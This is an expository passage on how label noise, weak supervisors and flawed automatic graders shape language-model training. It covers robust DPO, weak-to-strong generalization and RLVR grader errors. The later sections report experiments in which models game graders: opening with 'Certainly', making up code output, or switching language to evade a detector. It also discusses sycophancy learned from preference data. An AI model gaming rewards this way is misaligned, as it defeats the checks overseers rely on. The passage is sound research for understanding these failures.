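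The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise ratings of how much better a reply is, but not that it can tolerate biased ones. The researchers could have tested this by moving every rating one level towards the longer reply. That would have turned ties into preferences for the longer reply, and slight preferences for the shorter reply into ties.

### Flips on close pairs

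In practice, people probably mislabel pairs by accident more often when the two replies are almost equally good. Suppose half of the pairs are clear, with 95% of people choosing the same reply, and half are close, with 55% choosing the same one. The table compares flipping 10% of all labels, spread evenly over the pairs, with flipping the same number on close pairs only.

| | No flips | 10% flips on all pairs | Same number on close pairs only |
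|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's share of labels, clear pairs | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Majority's share of labels, close pairs | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Labels that match the majority choice | 75% | 70% | 74% |

Uniform flips lower a good model's match rate by five points, while flips concentrated on close pairs lower it by only one. The concentrated flips leave clear preferences intact but make close ones harder to learn. They multiply the number of labels needed to detect the majority on a close pair by 2.8, compared with about 1.6 for uniform flips.

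Flips on close pairs are also harder to correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a version of DPO that can reverse labels it identifies as unreliable. With one setting, the share of flips it reversed rose from 27% to 85% as the flips became more clear-cut, and it discarded almost no correct labels.

Errors on close pairs may matter less for the finished chatbot. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with extra labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger. One version gave every pair equal weight, and the other used strong preferences more often. The first matched 80% of held-out preference labels and the second 71%. But a larger reward model scored the second version's replies higher than ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for the first.

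Chittepu and colleagues think that learning weak preferences made the first version worse at learning strong ones. The match rate counts every pair equally, so it can rise while the chatbot's replies get worse. The labels came from language models' scores, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect of human slips.

### Biases that a reward model learns

Now suppose annotators tend to choose the more assertive of two replies, whether or not it is right. A model can recognise assertive wording, so it can learn this bias. The bias can do harm even if it decides only a minority of the labels. Only the top answer counted for the MNIST digit classifier, but a reward model learns how often people prefer each reply, and reinforcement learning then uses the scores. If assertive wording turns an even split into 60 to 40, the assertive reply scores about 0.4 higher, and the chatbot can then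 earn higher scores by sounding more assertive.

Researchers have measured some biases of this kind. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's own views. Sharma and colleagues also found this tendency to flatter users, called sycophancy, in several commercial chatbots. Language models that serve as judges favour long replies, a bias that *RLTHF* calls well documented. To counter it, the *RLTHF* team instructed their own judge to favour concise replies.

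Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of bias, the state that annotators are in while they work. Their argument is that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may start to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If f is the share of labels from people in such a state, and δ is the change in their probability of choosing one reply, then

Share preferring the reply = original share + f × δ

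In one of their examples, 20% of the labels come from affected annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. An even split then becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the shift.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this small shift into a score difference of 0.12. Reinforcement learning can amplify it, because the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/β). With β at 0.1, the value *RLTHF* used for DPO on HH-RLHF, the odds would more than triple. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

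Nobody has measured this effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare chatbot replies. They predict that annotators will increasingly prefer unconditional validation as they see more distressing material, but testing this would require annotation companies' internal records. They say the hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

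### The robust DPO correction and its limits

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, corrects for random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss for an assumed flip rate ε:

Robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives the truly preferred reply a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if it is flipped. With ε at 10%, the robust loss is 0.05 for a right label and 1.78 for a flipped one. Nine out of ten labels are right, so the average robust loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

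Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, so dividing the observed lead by 1 − 2ε restores it. The division also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of 1.25 when ε is 10% and 5 when it is 40%. At 50%, 1 − 2ε is zero and the lead can't be recovered, because the labels no longer contain any information about the preference.

The correction needs the right flip rate, which developers usually can't estimate from noisy labels alone. The guide suggests that real rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%. A developer who used the 25% estimate for HH-RLHF as the flip rate would overcorrect, turning a genuine 70 to 30 split into 90 to 10, and an 80 to 20 split into an impossible 110 to −10. The developer would be mistaking legitimate disagreement for error and training the model to ignore the minority.

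Even with the right flip rate, the correction can't remove a bias, because it enlarges every lead by the same factor, including those held by the wrong reply. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the accurate reply, but a bias towards assertive wording lowers its share of the labels to 45%. With ε at 10%, robust DPO treats that share as about 44%, slightly further from the true 60%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues tested several methods on errors that depend on the replies. They reversed the label of every pair above a threshold based on features such as length, so anyone who knew the rule could predict the errors. They used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a variant of HH-RLHF in which the preferred replies are easy to recognise. The table shows how often a small language model ranked clean test pairs correctly. "Flipping-aware" is their version of DPO that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair,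 here from the lengths of the replies.

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden: DPO | HH_Golden: robust DPO | HH_Golden: flipping-aware | UltraFeedback: DPO | UltraFeedback: robust DPO | UltraFeedback: flipping-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
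| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

On HH_Golden, a model that learned every error would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Ordinary DPO came within four points of these scores, so it evidently learned most of the errors. Robust DPO helped somewhat at lower rates, perhaps because it strengthened the pattern that most labels shared. At 40%, it did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets and worse than guessing on UltraFeedback.

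*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure on HH-RLHF, using length-dependent flips that made shorter replies look better. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, another method that explicitly models noise, did worse than ordinary DPO.

The flipping-aware method did well because its designers built in the assumption that unusual labels on pairs with certain lengths are errors, which was true of the artificial flips. It corrects those labels using the pattern in the other pairs. In real data, people may have good reasons to prefer shorter replies to some questions, and the method could then remove a genuine preference.

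## Weak supervisors: what a stronger model learns from a weaker model's errors

An annotator who compares two chatbot replies can usually understand both. That will change if models become much more capable than their human supervisors. For example, nobody could reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so the labels would contain mistakes nobody could correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

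Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task, then use it to label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

The researchers know the true answers, so they can score all three models on them. They report how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student closes:

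Gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one test, the old image network AlexNet labelled ImageNet photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a newer network and trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or about 42%, between AlexNet's accuracy and what the newer network achieved with correct labels.

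A student can outperform its supervisor because it learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. But it may instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, even when the supervisor was very weak. The largest students often recovered over half. On the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

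### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. In their first experiment, they ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized language model and recorded the model's internal numbers, or features, for each question. Every supervisor and student was a linear classifier that used these features. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that supervisor lacked. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

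The student trained on three kinds of labels:

- **Reproducible errors.** These were a supervisor's own answers. The student did hardly better than the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random flips.** The team took the correct answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
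- **A mixture.** The team took the answers of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of them at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of that supervisor.

The polling argument explains all three results. Random flips leave most labels correct, so the correct rule fits them best. A supervisor's own answers follow a fixed rule, and where that rule is wrong, there are no correct labels to outnumber the errors. The supervisor's rule then fits the labels best, and the student can represent it exactly.

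An idealised case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 68% of the labels are right, and the student has unlimited data and can learn the correct rule.

| Source of the wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips only | 68% | 100% |
| A supervisor that is right 80% of the time, then 20% random flips | 68% | 80% |
| A supervisor that is right 68% of the time | 68% | 68% |

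In the second row, a label is right if the supervisor was right and no flip occurred, or if a flip corrected a mistake, so label accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The student averages out the flips and keeps the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tried adding random noise to weak labels so that students would imitate them less. The students did imitate them less well early in training, but ended up no more accurate. This may be because random flips shrink every majority, including the wrong ones, without overturning any.

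In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned whole language models on several tasks. They started from correct answers and flipped the same number of labels in each version, choosing random questions, the longest or shortest ones, those where the ceiling model was least certain, or those it got right most confidently. They also used equally accurate labels from a real weak model. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the student quickly learned the errors, because length is easy to recognise. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training. With the real weak model's labels, it often moved towards the correct answers first and learned the weak model's mistakes later.

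In the last experiment, the team added a sentence to every question giving the weak model's answer, so the student could match the labels by copying it. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The labels were as accurate as before and had only become easier to predict.

### Whether larger students copy more mistakes

A student that was always right would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that agrees on 80% must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found this excess agreement on all their tasks, so the students copied some errors.

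Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's labels, even though larger models have more capacity to fit them. This trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when training data is limited.

That condition matters because, with unlimited data, a student trained this way should match the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. There were signs of this on the ChatGPT preference data, where the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that data, and about 15 points more on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires true answers, which a real supervisor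 of a more capable model would not have.

The trend may also not carry over to human supervisors. Language models learn from so much human writing that they are probably much better at predicting human mistakes than a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. They also point out that the student may have seen many of the answers in its pretraining text, which would make its knowledge easier to bring out. The AlexNet test avoids the second problem because the student network had never trained on image labels.

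An extra training term reduced imitation by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the weak supervisor's answer was written into the question, students recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, even with this term.

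### What theory says about inherited errors

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), for a student to correct its supervisor, it must be unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, a student that treats two similar questions alike can't copy a mistake on one without getting the other wrong.

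Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out when a student beats its teacher in ridge regression. This method predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. A small penalty lets the model fit chance patterns in its data, while a large one shrinks the weights too far towards zero. With the strength of the signal set to 1, the best penalty for the teacher is

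λ* = variance of the noise in its training labels × (number of features / number of training examples)

A teacher whose penalty is below λ* has learned too much noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can often remove some of it. If the teacher's penalty is λ* or higher, no student of this type can do better than the teacher. For example, if the true weight is 1 and the teacher has shrunk it to 0.6, the teacher's labels follow 0.6 exactly, and the student's penalty can only shrink the weight further.

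Moniri and Hassani also describe two ways a student can beat even a well-tuned teacher. First, the student's penalty may suit the task better than the teacher's, for example by shrinking unimportant features more than important ones. Second, a pretrained student may learn the easy part of a task from the teacher and keep its own knowledge of a harder part that the teacher never learned. Burns and colleagues hope for something similar to the second with language models.

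More labels always help when the errors are random flips, but they can do harm when the labels come from a weak teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved this for linear regression without a regularization penalty in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student beats the teacher only if the number of labels lies in an intermediate range. With too few, it learns too little, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's noise. That noise may have come from random errors in the teacher's own training data, but the trained teacher makes the same error every time it sees the same input, so the error is systematic for the student.

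Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, similarly warn that too much optimisation makes a student rely too heavily on weak labels. How much a student can gain also depends on the setting. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. In other cases, the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out much of a teacher's noise, but anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent limits what the student can learn from it.

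### Two equally accurate supervisors

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, showed that equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Their theory covers students that keep the part of the labels they can represent and lose the rest. The student's squared error is then

Student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

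Suppose a student model predicts rents from the size of a flat and has no information about the street. Even with correct labels, its average squared error is 2, a figure from Li and Cai's two-dimensional example. One supervisor's errors are mostly about the street, and another's are mostly about the effect of size.

| Average squared error | Supervisor who misjudges streets | Supervisor who misjudges size |
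|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error related to the street | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error related to size | 1 | 4 |
| Supervisor's total error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's total error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The first student does better than its supervisor because flats of the same size are on many streets, so the errors about streets average out. The second student learns the wrong effect of size and does worse than its supervisor.

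Nobody can tell these supervisors apart by their predictions alone, even with unlimited unlabelled examples, because the same predictions can contain different errors depending on the truth. Li and Cai constructed two cases in which the supervisors make identical predictions, but training on the first supervisor's labels helps in one case and hurts in the other. Without clean labels, any method for deciding whether to train on those labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The number of clean labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many distinct options they offer, not on the size of the student. The results apply to squared error and linear learners, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

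In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 supervisor-student pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Students gained more from training on their supervisor's labels when the two models' mistakes had overlapped less beforehand, with a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and gain. Much of this correlation was due to differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and controlling for those differences reduced it to −0.35. The students also learned things from their supervisors that they would have missed otherwise. On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct answers got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time.

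### Correcting the weak labels

*Trust Functions* (2026) describes one approach, which is to identify the correct weak labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, instead replace suspicious labels with the student's answers. Their labels are whole written answers, such as solutions to maths problems, database code and replies to instructions.

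They first trained larger models, the students, on a small model's answers. As in the earlier work, the students beat their supervisor but copied some of its errors. The small model then compared pairs of the students' answers, and the team trained the students on these comparisons with DPO, which gave little or no improvement. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the students overfitted to the faulty comparisons. A strong penalty prevented the large changes the students needed to unlearn the errors in the original answers.

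Their alternative splits the training data in half, trains a model on each half, and has each model write new answers for the half it did not train on. The supervisor compares the new answers with the old ones and replaces up to 15% of the old ones per round. A new model then trains from scratch on the updated data. This method beat DPO in all four tests with small-model supervisors. As with the pugs, splitting the data can't help when both halves contain the same kind of error, and a supervisor that made the error once will tend to prefer the wrong answer again.

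Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people, who had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest", described a forest missing from maps. Another worker later replaced this answer with a model's correct explanation. Label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. As Ye and colleagues recognise, though, the study resembles hurried labelling more than a task beyond people's abilities, because the workers could still compare answers fairly well under time pressure.

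On small models, newer methods close nearly the whole gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a student on a weaker model's preference labels. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, whereas two researchers who spent seven days tuning four earlier methods recovered at most 23%.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, uses features of each example, such as the supervisor's confidence, to estimate how likely its weak label is to be wrong. Another, which recovered 75%, favours examples whose labels match those of similar examples in the student's internal representation. This filter removes scattered errors but would keep a cluster like the pugs labelled "cat", so its success suggests that many of this supervisor's errors were scattered in the student's representation.

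The agents could have their predictions scored against the true answers as often as they liked, which would be impossible on tasks that nobody can check. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, a gain that could be due to chance.

### Which human errors a model could predict

A model can learn a human error if most people make it on a recognisable kind of input. For instance, reviewers might approve code because it looks tidy, and a model can recognise tidy code. Widespread misconceptions are probably even easier to learn, because the model has already read them many times. A model can't predict a slip of the finger, and when a question is so hard that people guess, it may be able to predict that they will guess but not what they will answer.

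Measuring how many human errors are predictable requires questions that are hard for the labellers but have known answers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise a strong model. A first step would be to check whether different people make mistakes on the same questions, using the overlap measure from Goel and colleagues:

Overlap = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

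Suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, the overlap is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

We can't tell from this amount of overlap alone whether a model would learn the mistakes. The two people would have the same overlap if they knew the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest, or if they shared a misconception about roughly 9% of the questions and made independent slips on the others. With enough data, a model would learn the misconception, but the guesses would contain no consistent wrong answer to learn. Asking ten people each question would distinguish the two cases, because guesses split about evenly, while a shared misconception produces ten identical wrong answers.

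The more direct test is to train a model on some people's labels, give it new questions that other people have answered, and count how often it repeats the majority's mistakes. Because a model also makes mistakes of its own, the test would need two comparison models, one trained on correct answers and one on correct answers with an equal number of random flips. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes between failures that a strong model inherits from weak labels and those that arise where the weak model is uncertain.

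The test would have to cover several model sizes and amounts of data to show whether larger students also copy fewer mistakes from human supervisors. Ye and colleagues did not test this in their human study, where they used only one size of student and measured the overall quality of its replies instead of how often it repeated the workers' errors.

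## Automatic graders in reinforcement learning: random and systematic reward errors

For some tasks, software can replace the human labeller. A program can compare the solution to a maths problem with an answer key, or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train language models. The model writes the examples itself, and the label for each is a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

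A training step usually works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

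Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A grader makes a false positive when it passes a wrong answer and a false negative when it fails a right one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that graders using simple answer-matching rules mostly make false negatives. On MATH-500, a common set of 500 maths problems, one such grader failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language-model graders pass a response containing only a colon.

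### How random errors scale the signal

Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, whatever the answers contain. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap between them is 0.7, compared with 1 for a correct grader. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The same factor, J = 1 − FP − FN, scales the advantages. Let FP and FN be the false positive and false negative rates, and let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. The average reward is then p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP, which equals FP + Jp.

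- A right answer is above the average by (1 − FN) − (FP + Jp) = J(1 − p).
- A wrong answer is below the average by (FP + Jp) − FP = Jp.

| With 40% of answers right | Correct grader | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of a right answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward of a wrong answer | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average reward of the group | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Right answer compared with the average | +0.60 | +0.42 |
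| Wrong answer compared with the average | −0.40 | −0.28 |

Both differences shrink to 70% of their former size but keep their direction. When the two error rates are equal, J is the factor 1 − 2ρ from the worked example. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the 70% to 71% here.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the sign of J affects a whole training run. Right answers gradually take over if J is positive, wrong answers take over if it is negative, and the model drifts if it is zero. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with artificially noisy test results, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. They conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive and the model sometimes gets the question right.

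Real training runs end before the slower learner has caught up, so the mix of errors matters as well as J. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. False positives probably did more harm because most of the model's answers were wrong. If 15 of 100 answers are right, a grader with 60% false positives and 10% false negatives passes 51 wrong answers and about 14 right ones. With the two rates swapped, it passes about 9 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so a much larger share of the answers it passes are right.

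Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so when J is 0.2, the penalty has the same effect as one five times as strong would have with a correct grader.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) undoes the scaling by replacing each reward with (reward − FP) / J. For the grader above, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction has to come after the comparison with the group, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel an earlier correction. Like the correction for preference labels, it needs the error rates and assumes that errors don't depend on what the answer contains.

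### The dispute over noisy rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that a model can learn from very noisy rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems passed and every right one failed. With 40% of the problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With 50% reversed, training failed. J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%, so the results fit the theory.

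Qwen's earlier training also helped. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the model's reasoning became so long that it ran out of space. Much of the improvement therefore came from abilities that Qwen already had, and bringing these out takes little information from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at reasoning, collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

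In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute that RLVR is robust to noise. Shao and colleagues had made a dataset from a model's wrong answers to maths problems and treated it as 100% wrong. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the answers were right and removed them. These had been marked wrong because the original answer key listed only one of several valid answers, or because the checking software did not recognise an equivalent form. Lv and colleagues did not use this dataset, so the finding doesn't affect their result. Zhu and Kang object to that result on the grounds that real checkers usually follow fixed rules and don't flip rewards at random.

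They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, using the wrong answers as the answer key. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with a correct key, and about the same as when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. Across their benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. A method by Cai and colleagues for correcting random noise did not help, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

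They found similar harm from real human mistakes. In a sample of 600 training examples for writing database queries, 62% had a wrong reference query. Correcting those queries raised the accuracy of five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

At similar noise levels, the two teams' drops in maths scores are closer than their conclusions suggest. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Lv and colleagues' MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making half of the answer key wrong lowered Zhu and Kang's maths score by a little over 3 points. But Lv and colleagues' model started at 5% and gained about 67 points, so its drop looks small by comparison.

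Reversing the reward on a question rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a wrong answer key rewards one particular mistake. In Zhu and Kang's data, it is a mistake the model had already made. Their model was likely to repeat those mistakes during training, so its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one. Errors in such a key are closer to systematic ones, since someone who knows the model can often predict them from the question.

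*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of a false entry in the answer key depends on whether the model can produce that answer. One condition used false entries that the model was unlikely to write. All its attempts at those questions were marked wrong, so the advantages were zero and the model learned nothing from them. The other condition used wrong answers that the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 24.8% before training.

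| Share of the key that is wrong | Answers the model is unlikely to write | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

At 90%, the model's own mistakes left it worse than before training, while the unreachable answers still allowed a large gain. But the two conditions hardly differed at 50%, and the experiment used only 800 problems, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

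Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that tolerance for one type of noise varied widely between models and subjects, so the type of noise can't explain everything. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. When 50% were wrong, Qwen got worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, and Llama models got worse in maths and science. In maths, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

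Rahman and colleagues link a model's tolerance of reward errors to whether its reasoning steps support its final answer. They further trained a small Llama model on maths text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. The model could then improve with 70% of the answers wrong, which the standard version had failed to do.

Training settings explain part of the remaining disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training had a fixed length, included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and lacked the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit raised the noisy run's accuracy by about 6 points.

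The effect of flipped rewards also depends on whether they affect whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues write that flipping single answers has little effect on final performance, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping 10% of single answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In the same study, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2 points. One possible reason is that a group of eight right answers normally produces no update, because all eight get the same reward. If the grader marks one of them wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6, and the model learns to avoid a correct solution. If the grader marks all eight wrong, their rewards are still equal, so there is still no update.

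Lv and colleagues' result is therefore credible when the model is capable, there are plenty of questions, and the errors have no pattern. It is a poor guide to what happens when the answer key is faulty or the grader has a consistent weakness.

### Systematic errors on an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built consistent weaknesses into a grader to study them. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Software can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew each model's true accuracy. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question.

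Some of the graders made random errors. Others rejected correct answers in a certain format, accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number, or accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives model accuracy on new questions after training.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
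| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly just delayed learning. Accuracy rose more slowly but ended near the level reached with clean training. When the grader marked half of OLMo's right answers wrong, the model had still not fully caught up after 500 steps. The formula bracket also caused only a delay, because the models learned to leave it out.

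Passing near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, nearly all wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the false-positive rate had risen to almost 1 and J had fallen to almost zero, and the models stopped improving. Passing answers that opened with "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The models learned to open with the word and then mostly solved the sum correctly, but a wrong answer now earned as much reward as a right one.

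With "python", training collapsed. The models learned to write code and make up its output, since they had no way to run it. The formula for random errors can't predict this. The grader never marked a right answer wrong, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not be negative. But all the false positives were answers with code. Suppose a model gets 20% of sums right in ordinary text and 5% when it writes code. Under this grader, the ordinary answers pass 20% of the time and the answers with code always pass, so training favours code.

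Systematic false negatives did much less harm, even when they were extremely common. One grader failed every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both models then improved, though late. A model can avoid such errors by changing how it answers, but it still has to be right to earn a reward. It can't avoid them if it has no alternative, for example when a grader fails every answer in some field.

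### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues use conditional advantage to explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects. To calculate it, they take the answers that contain a pattern and average the advantages that a correct grader would have given them. For a single question, this amounts to

Conditional advantage = (accuracy with the pattern − overall accuracy) / standard deviation of the correct rewards

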